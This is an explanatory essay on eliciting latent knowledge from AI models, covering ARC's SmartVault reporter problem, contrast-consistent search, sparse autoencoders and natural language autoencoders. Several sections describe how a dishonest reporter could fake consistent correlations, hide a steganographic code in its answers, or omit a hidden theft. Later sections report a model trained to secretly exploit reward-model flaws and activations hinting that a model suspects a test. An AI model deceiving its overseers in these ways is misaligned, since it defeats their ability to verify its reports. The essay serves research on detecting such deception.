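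The method turns this into a penalty by running the predictor on many inputs and asking the reporter the same question about each forecast. Counting the answers gives a probability for each one. A person then judges how plausible those probabilities would be if the reporter were an honest translator, and the less plausible they are, the larger the penalty.

A reporter can pass this check only if its answers are consistent across inputs it hasn't seen, which the developers can choose at random from an enormous number of possibilities. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory. A verifier with little computing power can check a much broader class of claims by questioning two powerful provers separately than by questioning one, because neither prover has access to the other's questions. If giving consistent false answers takes enough computation, honest translation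 could become the fastest way to pass.

### A correlation that gives the simulator away

In Christiano and colleagues' example, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. On one set of inputs, the SmartVault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping him and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2 per cent of the time.

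Some plans include an action, X, that looks harmless. For instance, the SmartVault might repeatedly read one memory location, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and eventually the camera. The predictor represents this mechanism and assigns a 49 per cent probability to tampering given X. A person can notice X but doesn't know what it does, so they still put the probability at 1 per cent. When X occurs, the diamond looks safe in about 50 per cent of the predictor's forecasts, while a person would expect it to look safe 2 per cent of the time.

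The human simulator takes the footage from the predictor and explains it with the human model. When the diamond looks safe, tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations under that model. The diamond looks safe half the time, so the simulator reports each explanation with probability 50% × 50% = 25%. It hardly ever reports both, because either one is enough to explain the footage.

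| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6.25% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.49% |

The simulator's answers are strongly anti-correlated, while the translator's are independent. The paper's figure of 0.5% for the simulator seems about twice as high as it should be. If the person treats the two events as independent, the chance of both is 50% × (0.01 × 0.01 / 0.02) = 0.25%, which makes the pattern even easier to notice.

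A real translator might report some anti-correlation too, perhaps because the SmartVault has the resources for only one of the two plans. The simulator's anti-correlation would still be stronger whenever X makes the diamond look safe more often than a person expects. If X makes it look safe less often, the simulator's correlation is positive instead. Developers would first use the reporter's answers on random inputs to find out which case applies, then penalise a correlation in that direction. They can do this without understanding X, but they have to notice it, which may take a lot of work.

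### Faking the right correlations

A bad reporter could learn to hide the pattern. It would start with the human simulator's answers and look for a feature X of the current input that would make two of them, such as "tampering" and "safe", suspiciously correlated. It would then adjust those answers to counteract the correlation, without contradicting the footage, and repeat this for enough combinations to lower its total loss.

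Most of this work depends only on the human model, so it takes little compute compared with a very large predictor. But to know which way to push, the reporter has to find out whether a person over- or underestimates how often the diamond looks safe given X. The obvious way is to run the predictor on several inputs that contain X, which could easily take longer than translating.

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample avoids this computation by using a model of intermediate size. Say the human Bayes net has N nodes, the intermediate model has 2N, and the predictor has 10¹² × N. Where the intermediate model disagrees with the human one, the human one is probably wrong, so the reporter can use the disagreement to decide which way to push its answers. If computation is proportional to model size, a single run of the predictor takes 500,000 times as much as a million runs of the intermediate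 model.

Such a small model may not be good enough. It would miss any attack that only the predictor represents, and plans using that attack would still produce the suspicious correlation. But the most suspicious correlations come from a person's largest errors, which a slightly better model may well catch. The reporter could then be a little less consistent than the translator and still score better overall because it is faster. The example doesn't show how much of the discrepancy a model with 2N nodes would remove.

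Raising the weight of the consistency penalty might not help either. The human model contains errors, so a translator's correct answers will sometimes look inconsistent to a person. A reporter that fakes its correlations can look more consistent than the translator, and a heavier penalty would then favour the faking reporter. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this is fatal to the approach.

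"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that any set of checks can probably be cheated, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. But it calls this argument far from watertight, and says some check might give direct translation a large computational advantage. It presents examining why a reporter's answers are consistent as a more promising approach.

### Small changes in the network's state

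Sam Marks, an entrant in the Alignment Research Center's contest, proposed a different comparison. In his example, there are ten attempted thefts, and in each the robber raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen takes 1 second to go up in the first attempt and half as long in each attempt after that. In the ninth it takes about 4 milliseconds, and the camera still records it going up. In the tenth it takes about 2 milliseconds and goes up entirely between two frames.

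The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because nearly the same thing happened in both. The human simulator says the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts and safe in the tenth. Developers could therefore look for pairs of inputs that put the predictor in almost the same state, and penalise the reporter if its answers about the two inputs differ a lot. They might use only questions whose answers should vary smoothly, such as where an object is and which way it faces.

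This works only if similar activations represent similar worlds. A predictor might instead represent the world in something like sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the state but reverses its meaning. The translator's answers would then have to change abruptly, and the simulator's could easily be smoother.

Developers could try to train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, but nobody knows whether a smooth representation exists in general. Even in ordinary physics, if the state includes a ball's momentum, a slight change in that momentum can abruptly change where the ball is a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center had found no definition of continuity that avoids these problems, or under which the translator is reliably smoother than the simulator.

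Other entrants suggested nearly the opposite, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. This should count against the simulator, which gives the same answer whenever two states lead to the same footage. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider compatible with the footage. Its answers would then vary a great deal without giving people any information about what happened.

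### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers have tested a simpler kind of consistency on real networks. If a network represents whether statements are true, it should give a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes on this requirement alone. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no labels, so the probes can't learn mistakes from human labels.

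For each yes-or-no question, the researchers record the model's activations on a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is the last word. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" example, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then converts each example into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss on one question is:

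loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence and is zero when the probe gives at least one of the texts a probability of 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
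| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe could get a perfect score by giving every text a probability of 0.5 if the objective had no confidence term, or a probability of 0 if it had no consistency term.

The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the answer is 0.85, meaning "yes". Swapping the two probabilities gives 0.15, meaning "no", but leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine which end of the probe's direction is "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever end gave the higher accuracy. They also described a possible way to identify the "true" end without labels, using statements that join two claims with "and".

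"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. One model had already trained on most of the same data. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy. Asking the models directly, with their answers adjusted to be half "yes" and half "no", gave 67.2 per cent, and probes trained on true labels reached 83.7 per cent. CCS was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt as direct questioning.

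Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS was 83.8 per cent, compared with 82.1 before, but it fell from 81.0 to 73.5 when CCS used activations from the later part of the network. Starting prompts with correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the drop may have come from the unusual format rather than the false answers. None of the experiments involved a model that was trying to deceive anyone.

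### Other features pass the same test

A human simulator can do well on this loss. A person who thinks a theft is 5 per cent likely also thinks "no theft" is 95 per cent likely, so a reporter that gives that person's beliefs is perfectly consistent. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that any way of sorting questions into two groups can achieve the lowest possible loss.

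For the proof, let h be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the rest. The grouping can be arbitrary, such as by whether a question has an odd or even number of letters. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0.

A second theorem covers probes that don't reach zero loss. For any probe and any other sorting of the questions, there is a new probe that follows that sorting and has the same loss as the original. Wherever the original probe's answer disagrees with the sorting, the new probe replaces both probabilities with 1 minus themselves, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. This holds for a symmetrical version of the loss, which corrects a slight preference for low probabilities in Burns and colleagues' formula.

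Neither theorem shows that training would find such a probe or that the probe could be linear. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They compared CCS with two standard methods that don't use consistency: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means, which divides the data into clusters.

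In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. PCA, k-means and CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. PCA and k-means mostly detected which word had been added. Many of the CCS probes did too, some with 100 per cent accuracy, but others didn't, even though the probes differed only in their random starting values.

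In another experiment, the prompt stated Alice's opinion of the review, again chosen at random to be positive or negative. Alice was a made-up character. The methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This looks like a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

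A third experiment rules out such a simple match. In the prompt, Alice, who dislikes capitalism, gives the wrong topic for any text about a company. The prompt included examples of her doing so, but not her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes still predicted Alice's wrong answer for companies, while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means were much less affected.

The success of CCS in the original experiments may owe little to consistency. Burns and colleagues' version of PCA scored 70.1 per cent, barely below CCS, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies would explain. Pairing each statement with its opposite may explain most of the success, by making truth one of the largest remaining differences between the activations. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS removes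 the most salient difference, the wording, and implicitly assumes that the next most salient is knowledge.

That diagnosis suggests grouping the pairs into clusters and subtracting each cluster's own averages. If the "Banana" prompts formed one cluster and the "Shed" prompts another, this should also remove the distracting word's effect. It wouldn't help when the distracting feature is a plausible belief that doesn't divide the data so neatly.

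Burns has replied more broadly that only a few features in a network will behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each coherent set of beliefs obeys the same consistency rules as knowledge. For the same reason, they expect additional rules to exclude features that track random words, but not features that track the beliefs of simulated people. They present this as a conjecture about future methods, since their experiments covered only existing ones.

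### Looking for coherent labels

Most later methods for finding truth in activations use labels, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) notes. The most successful recent work without labels applies consistency to a model's outputs instead. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a complete set of labels for a dataset that the model itself finds coherent, then fine-tune the model on those labels. They call this internal coherence maximization (ICM), and its score for a set of labels is:

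score = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to label yᵢ for example xᵢ after seeing the other examples with their labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms. With four labels, the sum is 4 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.42 if the model gives each a probability of 0.9, and about −2.77 if it gives each 0.5. Labels that follow one recognisable concept score higher than random ones because the model can predict each from the others. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, so the score subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same addition problem as correct.

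The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. To avoid getting stuck, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, but less often as the search continues.

Fine-tuning on these labels matched fine-tuning on true labels for mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. It beat fine-tuning on crowdworkers' labels for judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

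One test of ICM resembles the problem of a reporter that has information its labellers lack. The task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time, while ICM reached 80 per cent, the same as with true labels. It recovered a fact that people mostly couldn't judge, rather than reproducing their guesses. ICM failed completely on another task, where the "better" poem was whichever mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem corresponds to that rule.

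Both results depend on which concept is easiest for the model to predict. In the SmartVault, "what happened" and "what an observer would believe" would each give a coherent set of labels, and the one the model predicts with more confidence would score better.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats ICM, debate between models and bootstrapping, in which a model learns from its own earlier answers, as ways of finding the set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. This set also has the shortest description length, measured with the model's probabilities. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice because it comes closest to the process that generated the data. That prior can help a reporter, but much of the data is human writing, so a common mistake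 may have a shorter description than the truth.

In experiments by Canavan and colleagues, salient features misled CCS, PCA and a relative of ICM that needs less compute. In this relative, the model labels examples repeatedly, using each round's labels to guide the next. On comments from a news site, for example, most methods tended to detect toxicity because it was so salient, even when the prompt was about a different quality.

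They also combined the predictions of several unsupervised predictors, hoping that at least one had found the right feature. This is similar to Burns's suggestion of listing the candidates. Combining the predictions sometimes helped, but not reliably.

No method coped reliably with unbalanced data either. One test involved recognising malicious computer commands after training on examples of which 50, 99 or 100 per cent were safe. CCS is particularly weak when every training example is safe. "Yes, this is safe" is then always true, so subtracting the average activations removes the representation of its truth along with that of the word "Yes". Records from a real vault would be similarly unbalanced, because thefts are rare.

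## Do features that rebuild the network's state match human categories?

Researchers use contrast-consistent search to look for a single feature, truth. They can instead try to split a network's activations into all the features they contain, then look for the human category among them. If the predictor has inferred that a thief took the diamond, its activations contain that information, so any set of features that rebuilds the activations exactly must contain it too. Training needs no labels, because the score depends only on how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals.

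The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns the activations x into a list f of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder stores a dictionary with one direction for each feature, and adds up the directions of the active features to produce the rebuilt activations x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(f)

The function σ prevents negative strengths. The penalty S(f) grows with the number of active features or with their total strength, and λ is its weight. GPT-2, an early language model, has 768 activations per word at each layer. One published autoencoder for it has a dictionary of 25,000 features, about 65 of which are active at a time. The dictionary is larger because a network can represent more features than it has activations by letting their directions overlap.

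Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this loss would be just as low if nobody could make sense of the features. Researchers name the features after training by reading the inputs that activate each one most, then check whether the name predicts when the feature will be active on other text. A wrong name can pass this check if the property it describes occurs alongside the right one.

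### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

The sparsity penalty can damage a category even when the rebuilt activations are perfect. Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" as a direction s and the word "short" as a direction w, so that its activation on "short" is s + w. A readable dictionary contains s and w, and both features are active on "short". Another dictionary contains s and the merged direction s + w. It needs only the merged feature on "short", so it leaves the "starts with S" feature off. Out of 1,000 words, say 100 start with S, and 20 of those are "short":

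| Dictionary | Active on 80 other S-words | Active on 20 uses of "short" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and w | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| s and s + w | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, so the penalty selects the merged one for any positive λ. The result is the same if the penalty adds up the features' strengths instead of counting active features. If s and w are perpendicular and have length 1, the merged direction has length √2, so the strengths for "short" add up to about 1.41 instead of 2. Someone who inspects the first feature would still name it "starts with S", because it is active on all the other S-words.

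Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this failure "feature absorption". They first trained autoencoders on artificial activations made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoders recovered all four. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the autoencoders merged them as in the example above and left the two independent features intact.

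Researchers searched autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, for features that track a word's first letter. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often a feature is right when active with how many of the relevant cases it detects, was 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. But it stayed off on the word "short", which the model can spell. A feature for "short" was active instead and contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature normally would. When they removed that direction from the "short" feature, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

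Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had released. Larger and sparser autoencoders had more of it, and tuning size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. They think their measurements underestimate absorption, because they counted only cases where the main feature was completely off and a single other feature clearly took over.

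The same thing could happen in the SmartVault. "The diamond is gone and the camera shows a false picture" implies "the diamond is gone", just as "short" implies "starts with S". An autoencoder could merge the general category into the specific one. Its "diamond is gone" feature would then be active for ordinary thefts but not for thefts that people can't see.

The labelled linear probes that Chanin and colleagues trained for each letter in the spelling experiment didn't have this problem, and no autoencoder feature matched them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares probing methods on many more categories, and the gaps between its scores depend heavily on the category. On one dataset all nine scores were above 0.99, while on another they ranged from 0.55 to 0.86. A result for one category, such as first letters, may therefore not apply to others.

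### Replacing sparsity with description length

If sparsity causes the problem, a different penalty might avoid it. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing the autoencoder that describes the activations in the fewest bits, for a fixed level of error. This is the same principle that researchers have used to measure the simplicity of probes. If L features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the description of one word's activations takes at most about:

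L × (B + log₂ D)

Stating which feature is active takes log₂ D bits, so each active feature takes more bits to describe when the dictionary is larger. With L = 65, D = 25,000 and B = 7, the GPT-2 autoencoder needs 1,405 bits per word, while sending all 768 activations directly takes 5,376. A dictionary could instead have a separate entry for every possible passage of 128 words, so that only one feature is ever active. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this, but that figure seems to come from multiplying the two terms in the bracket. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the autoencoder needs. The comparison slightly favours the autoencoder because it recovers only 93 per cent of the variation in the activations.

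On images of handwritten digits, the features that minimised description length resembled pen strokes. Denser codes produced small fragments or points, and sparser codes produced features that looked like whole digits from the training set. The strokes are easier to recognise as parts that many digits share.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also considered two properties, A and B, and asked when an autoencoder should add a third feature for "A and B". The extra feature always lowers the number of active features, so an autoencoder optimised for sparsity should always add it. One optimised to minimise description length should add it only when A and B are strongly correlated.

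In absorption, one property implies the other, so the two can be strongly correlated. For the same 1,000 words, H(p) is the average number of bits needed to state whether a feature that occurs with probability p is active.

| Dictionary and code | Calculation | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|
| s and w, coded separately | H(0.10) + H(0.02) | 0.610 |
| s and s + w, coded separately | H(0.08) + H(0.02) | 0.544 |
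| s and w, with w coded only when s is active | H(0.10) + 0.10 × H(0.20) | 0.541 |

With separate codes, the merged dictionary also has the shorter description. The readable dictionary's description is slightly shorter if the code uses the fact that "short" occurs only among S-words. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest building autoencoders with this kind of tree structure. However, the table counts only the bits needed to identify the active features. If encoding each feature's strength takes another 7 bits, the merged dictionary again has the shorter description, because it uses 100 active features instead of 120. So the new penalty can prevent some unhelpful merging, but the result depends on the code as well as the network.

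### Dictionaries of different sizes

The loss also doesn't determine how many features the dictionary should have. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary could contain six features, such as "blue" and "square", and use two of them for each object. A larger one could contain all nine combinations, such as "blue square", and use only one for each object. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no feature for "blue".

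Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries approach a canonical list of features, meaning one that is unique, complete, and made of features that don't break down into smaller ones. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from one dictionary to another. Some features from a larger dictionary improved a smaller one's reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others overlapped with features already there and made the reconstruction worse until the researchers removed the old versions.

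Leask and colleagues tested whether the larger dictionaries' features were basic by training a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Small dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and large ones contained combinations of features. The researchers recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. This is practical when people can check the task's answers, but they would have no way to tell which size had the right feature for detecting a theft that nobody can see.

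Training on different data can also change the features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders can behave similarly without learning the same features.

### Are the learned features better than random ones?

An autoencoder can also rebuild activations well without finding the features that produced them. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations from known features and trained four leading types of autoencoder on them. Three of the four explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

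Real networks don't come with a list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues built baselines in which either the features' directions or the pattern of when they are active stayed random. Ordinary autoencoders did little better:

| Test | Random baseline | Trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the network's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

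These results show that the usual tests would give nearly the same scores if the trained features were meaningless, though the features may still be meaningful.

On another task, learned features were clearly better than random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used a dictionary of 131,072 features to match items, giving rare features more weight. As a control, the researchers replaced the encoder with a random one of the same size and about the same average sparsity. They had decided in advance to redescribe their result if the random version did about as well on half of 16 comparisons. On the biomedical matching tasks, the learned features scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random ones in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the correct match always comes first. The random features also did worse than the original activations on these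 tasks. The control was imperfect because 11 per cent of the random features were never active in the sample used to set their thresholds, but the gap is much larger than those in Korznikov and colleagues' tests.

A dictionary can help match items without having one feature for each human category. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) proposes a more direct test. The test searches for the group of features whose activity best agrees with human labels for a concept, then checks whether those features respond correctly to pairs of images that differ only in that concept. Using a group allows for categories that the autoencoder has split across several features. But choosing the group requires labels, so two groups could agree on every labelled image and still disagree on an unlabelled case, such as an undetected theft.

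### A reporter that helps another AI

Instead of searching a dictionary for the right feature, developers could reward the reporter for carrying information about the predictor's state. Rewarding answers that are hard to predict or that change with the state isn't enough, because random answers do well on both measures. Suppose a person who watches the footage would put the chance of a theft at 5 per cent. The reporter can use arbitrary digits from the predictor's activations to answer "stolen" in 5 per cent of such cases, whether or not the diamond is there. This random choice adds little computation, so if simulating the human takes much less computation than translating, it still will with the random choice included.

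Many entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest therefore wanted to reward useful variation. In the most common proposal, a second AI reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations, and the reporter earns more when the guess is close:

total loss = answer loss + λ × ‖z − D(answers)‖²

Here z is the predictor's state and D is the second AI. Suppose two equally likely states lead to the same footage, but the diamond is safe in the first and stolen in the second. The states differ only in one activation, which is 0 in the first and 10 in the second. The human simulator answers "safe" in both, so the second AI's best guess for the activation is 5 and its squared error is 25. The translator answers "safe" in the first and "stolen" in the second, so the second AI can identify the state and its error is 0.

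Random answers shouldn't do as well here. They may contain information about the state, but a second AI with limited computation could find it very hard to recover that information. Other entrants wanted the second AI to predict future observations, or to attack and defend sensors. The Alignment Research Center grouped these proposals with the main one because they face the same difficulty.

### Answers that carry a hidden code

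However, a false answer can still be informative if the two AIs share a code. The reporter might write "the diamond is on the pedestal" when the predictor's activation is 0, and "on the pedestal is the diamond" when it is 10. Both sentences mean the same thing to a person, but the second AI can recover the exact activation from the word order. With two possible wordings for each of 20 sentences, the reporter could distinguish 2²⁰ states, or about a million. Hiding a message in this way is called steganography.

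Developers could remove this code by rewriting every answer in standard words or by allowing only "yes" and "no". The reporter could still encode information in its answers to questions whose answers people don't know. For example, it might answer "yes" or "no" about the contents of a closed drawer to convey something unrelated about the predictor. Unless the true answers to these questions are completely unpredictable, arbitrary answers can carry more information than honest ones. Developers might then require the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter can't invent each one separately.

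In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample to these fixes, the reporter describes a complete world that a person would find believable and chooses that world's details to carry the code. Some details, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, place almost no constraint on answers about the vault. Developers could leave out questions that are obviously irrelevant, but footage of the vault also leaves many relevant details open. When tampering is plausible, whether it occurred is one of these details, so the reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code.

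A reporter may not always be able to compute such a code efficiently. The Alignment Research Center treated it as a substantial extra assumption that a reporter sometimes can, and gave prizes to proposals that failed only if that assumption held.

### Natural language autoencoders

In 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a system much like the one the entrants had proposed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h (the list of activations at one layer for one word) and describes it in English. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the average value of:

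‖h − R(description)‖²

The reconstructor, R, learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. There is no answer loss. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first train the verbaliser on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. They also penalise it for moving too far from that style.

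The fraction of variance explained measures reconstruction quality. It is 0 for always guessing the average activation vector and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The initial summaries scored 0.3 to 0.4, and training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. In early experiments without the initial summaries, however, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose. The researchers think enough training would probably lead to a hidden code even with the summaries. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found no hidden code in one released system's wording.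 Having an unrelated model rewrite the descriptions removed only 2.1 per cent of the difference in score between the right description and one written for another activation vector.

Paraphrasing preserves false statements, so paraphrasing tests can't detect a code that uses the content of the answers. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more revealing experiment on the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers asked Claude to write false descriptions of the text, trained the verbaliser to imitate them, and then trained the system for reconstruction as usual. A second system started from ordinary descriptions.

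| Starting descriptions | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The system that started from false descriptions reconstructed the activations almost as well, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible, meaning untrue of the text the model was reading.

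False claims may not have carried most of the information. Both systems usually quoted the last word correctly, and a system that started from only the final paragraph of each ordinary description, which was about the last word, still reached 0.67. But the false claims tended to stay close to the subject of the text, so the reconstructor could have learned which falsehoods go with which texts. In either case, the reconstruction score barely indicated whether a description was true.

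Training for reconstruction did remove content that didn't help reconstruct the activations. In another run, the initial descriptions all ended with a demand to destroy Carthage. The verbaliser stopped adding it within the first 12 per cent of reinforcement learning, because descriptions have a length limit and a sentence that never changes carries no information about the activations. But a false claim that varies with the activations can survive training, because it can help reconstruct them.

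### Identifying a state without describing it correctly

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation vector, and that a description can pass this test while being wrong about what the activations do. Denamganaï measured this difference by using the system's own reconstructor to score descriptions. The correct description scored higher than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than a copy of itself with one claim made false only 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 such pairs, the standard error was 6.7 points, so the second result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

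The loss explains this pattern because it compares the reconstruction with only one activation vector, so a description can score well without ruling out a close alternative. But Denamganaï assumed that the verbaliser's original descriptions were true. If some claims were already false before they were altered, replacing them with other false claims might make little difference, which would push the score towards 50 per cent. The test also covered only claims that people could check against the conversation.

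Larger systems' claims are more accurate, though many are still false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites figures for Claude Opus 4.6 showing that 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 24 per cent of claims about details. That system explained less of the variance than the Qwen systems did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. They trust a claim more when it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

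### Can the descriptions reveal what a model doesn't say?

The descriptions could still be useful if they bring out information that people wouldn't otherwise get. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with the language model Qwen3-8B. They gave the model either a text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activation vectors from that text, then asked for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question. Its activations therefore contained information that it didn't use when asked about the text directly, and descriptions trained for reconstruction included some of that information. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both were given the text, so a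 larger model could infer facts from the text that Qwen3-8B missed.

Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved in the first 100 steps of training for reconstruction. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and for naming the method behind an answer to a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser replaced this information with other details that helped reconstruction more.

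The same trade-off could lead a description to omit a theft. If the state of the vault's predictor mostly concerns visible things, a description of the footage would rebuild most of that state. If information about the theft accounts for an independent 1 per cent of the variance, leaving it out lowers the score by only 0.01, which is small compared with the 20 to 40 per cent the system already fails to explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see descriptions that quote the preceding text. They note that the verbaliser can't copy everything, because it has fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) and they train it on longer texts.

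Bazzani and Mossing also had an AI judge reward true claims and penalise false ones during the last 50 training steps, which substantially improved the accuracy of claims that could be checked against the text. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. In the SmartVault, a judge given only the footage might mark a true report of a hidden theft as false, so this reward would favour the human simulator.

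Anthropic has used the descriptions to look for signs that a model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if a description of any of 50 randomly chosen words mentioned an evaluation. They counted 4 per cent of ordinary coding transcripts. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Making the prompts more realistic usually lowered the rate. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activations might instead represent how artificial the prompt looks, which would also decrease as prompts became more realistic. The activations clearly track something relevant, but the experiment doesn't show which human category it matches.

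In another test, AI agents had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it on documents about the flaws of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers in training, and then trained it to exploit those flaws in secret. Agents that could read the descriptions found the cause even without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

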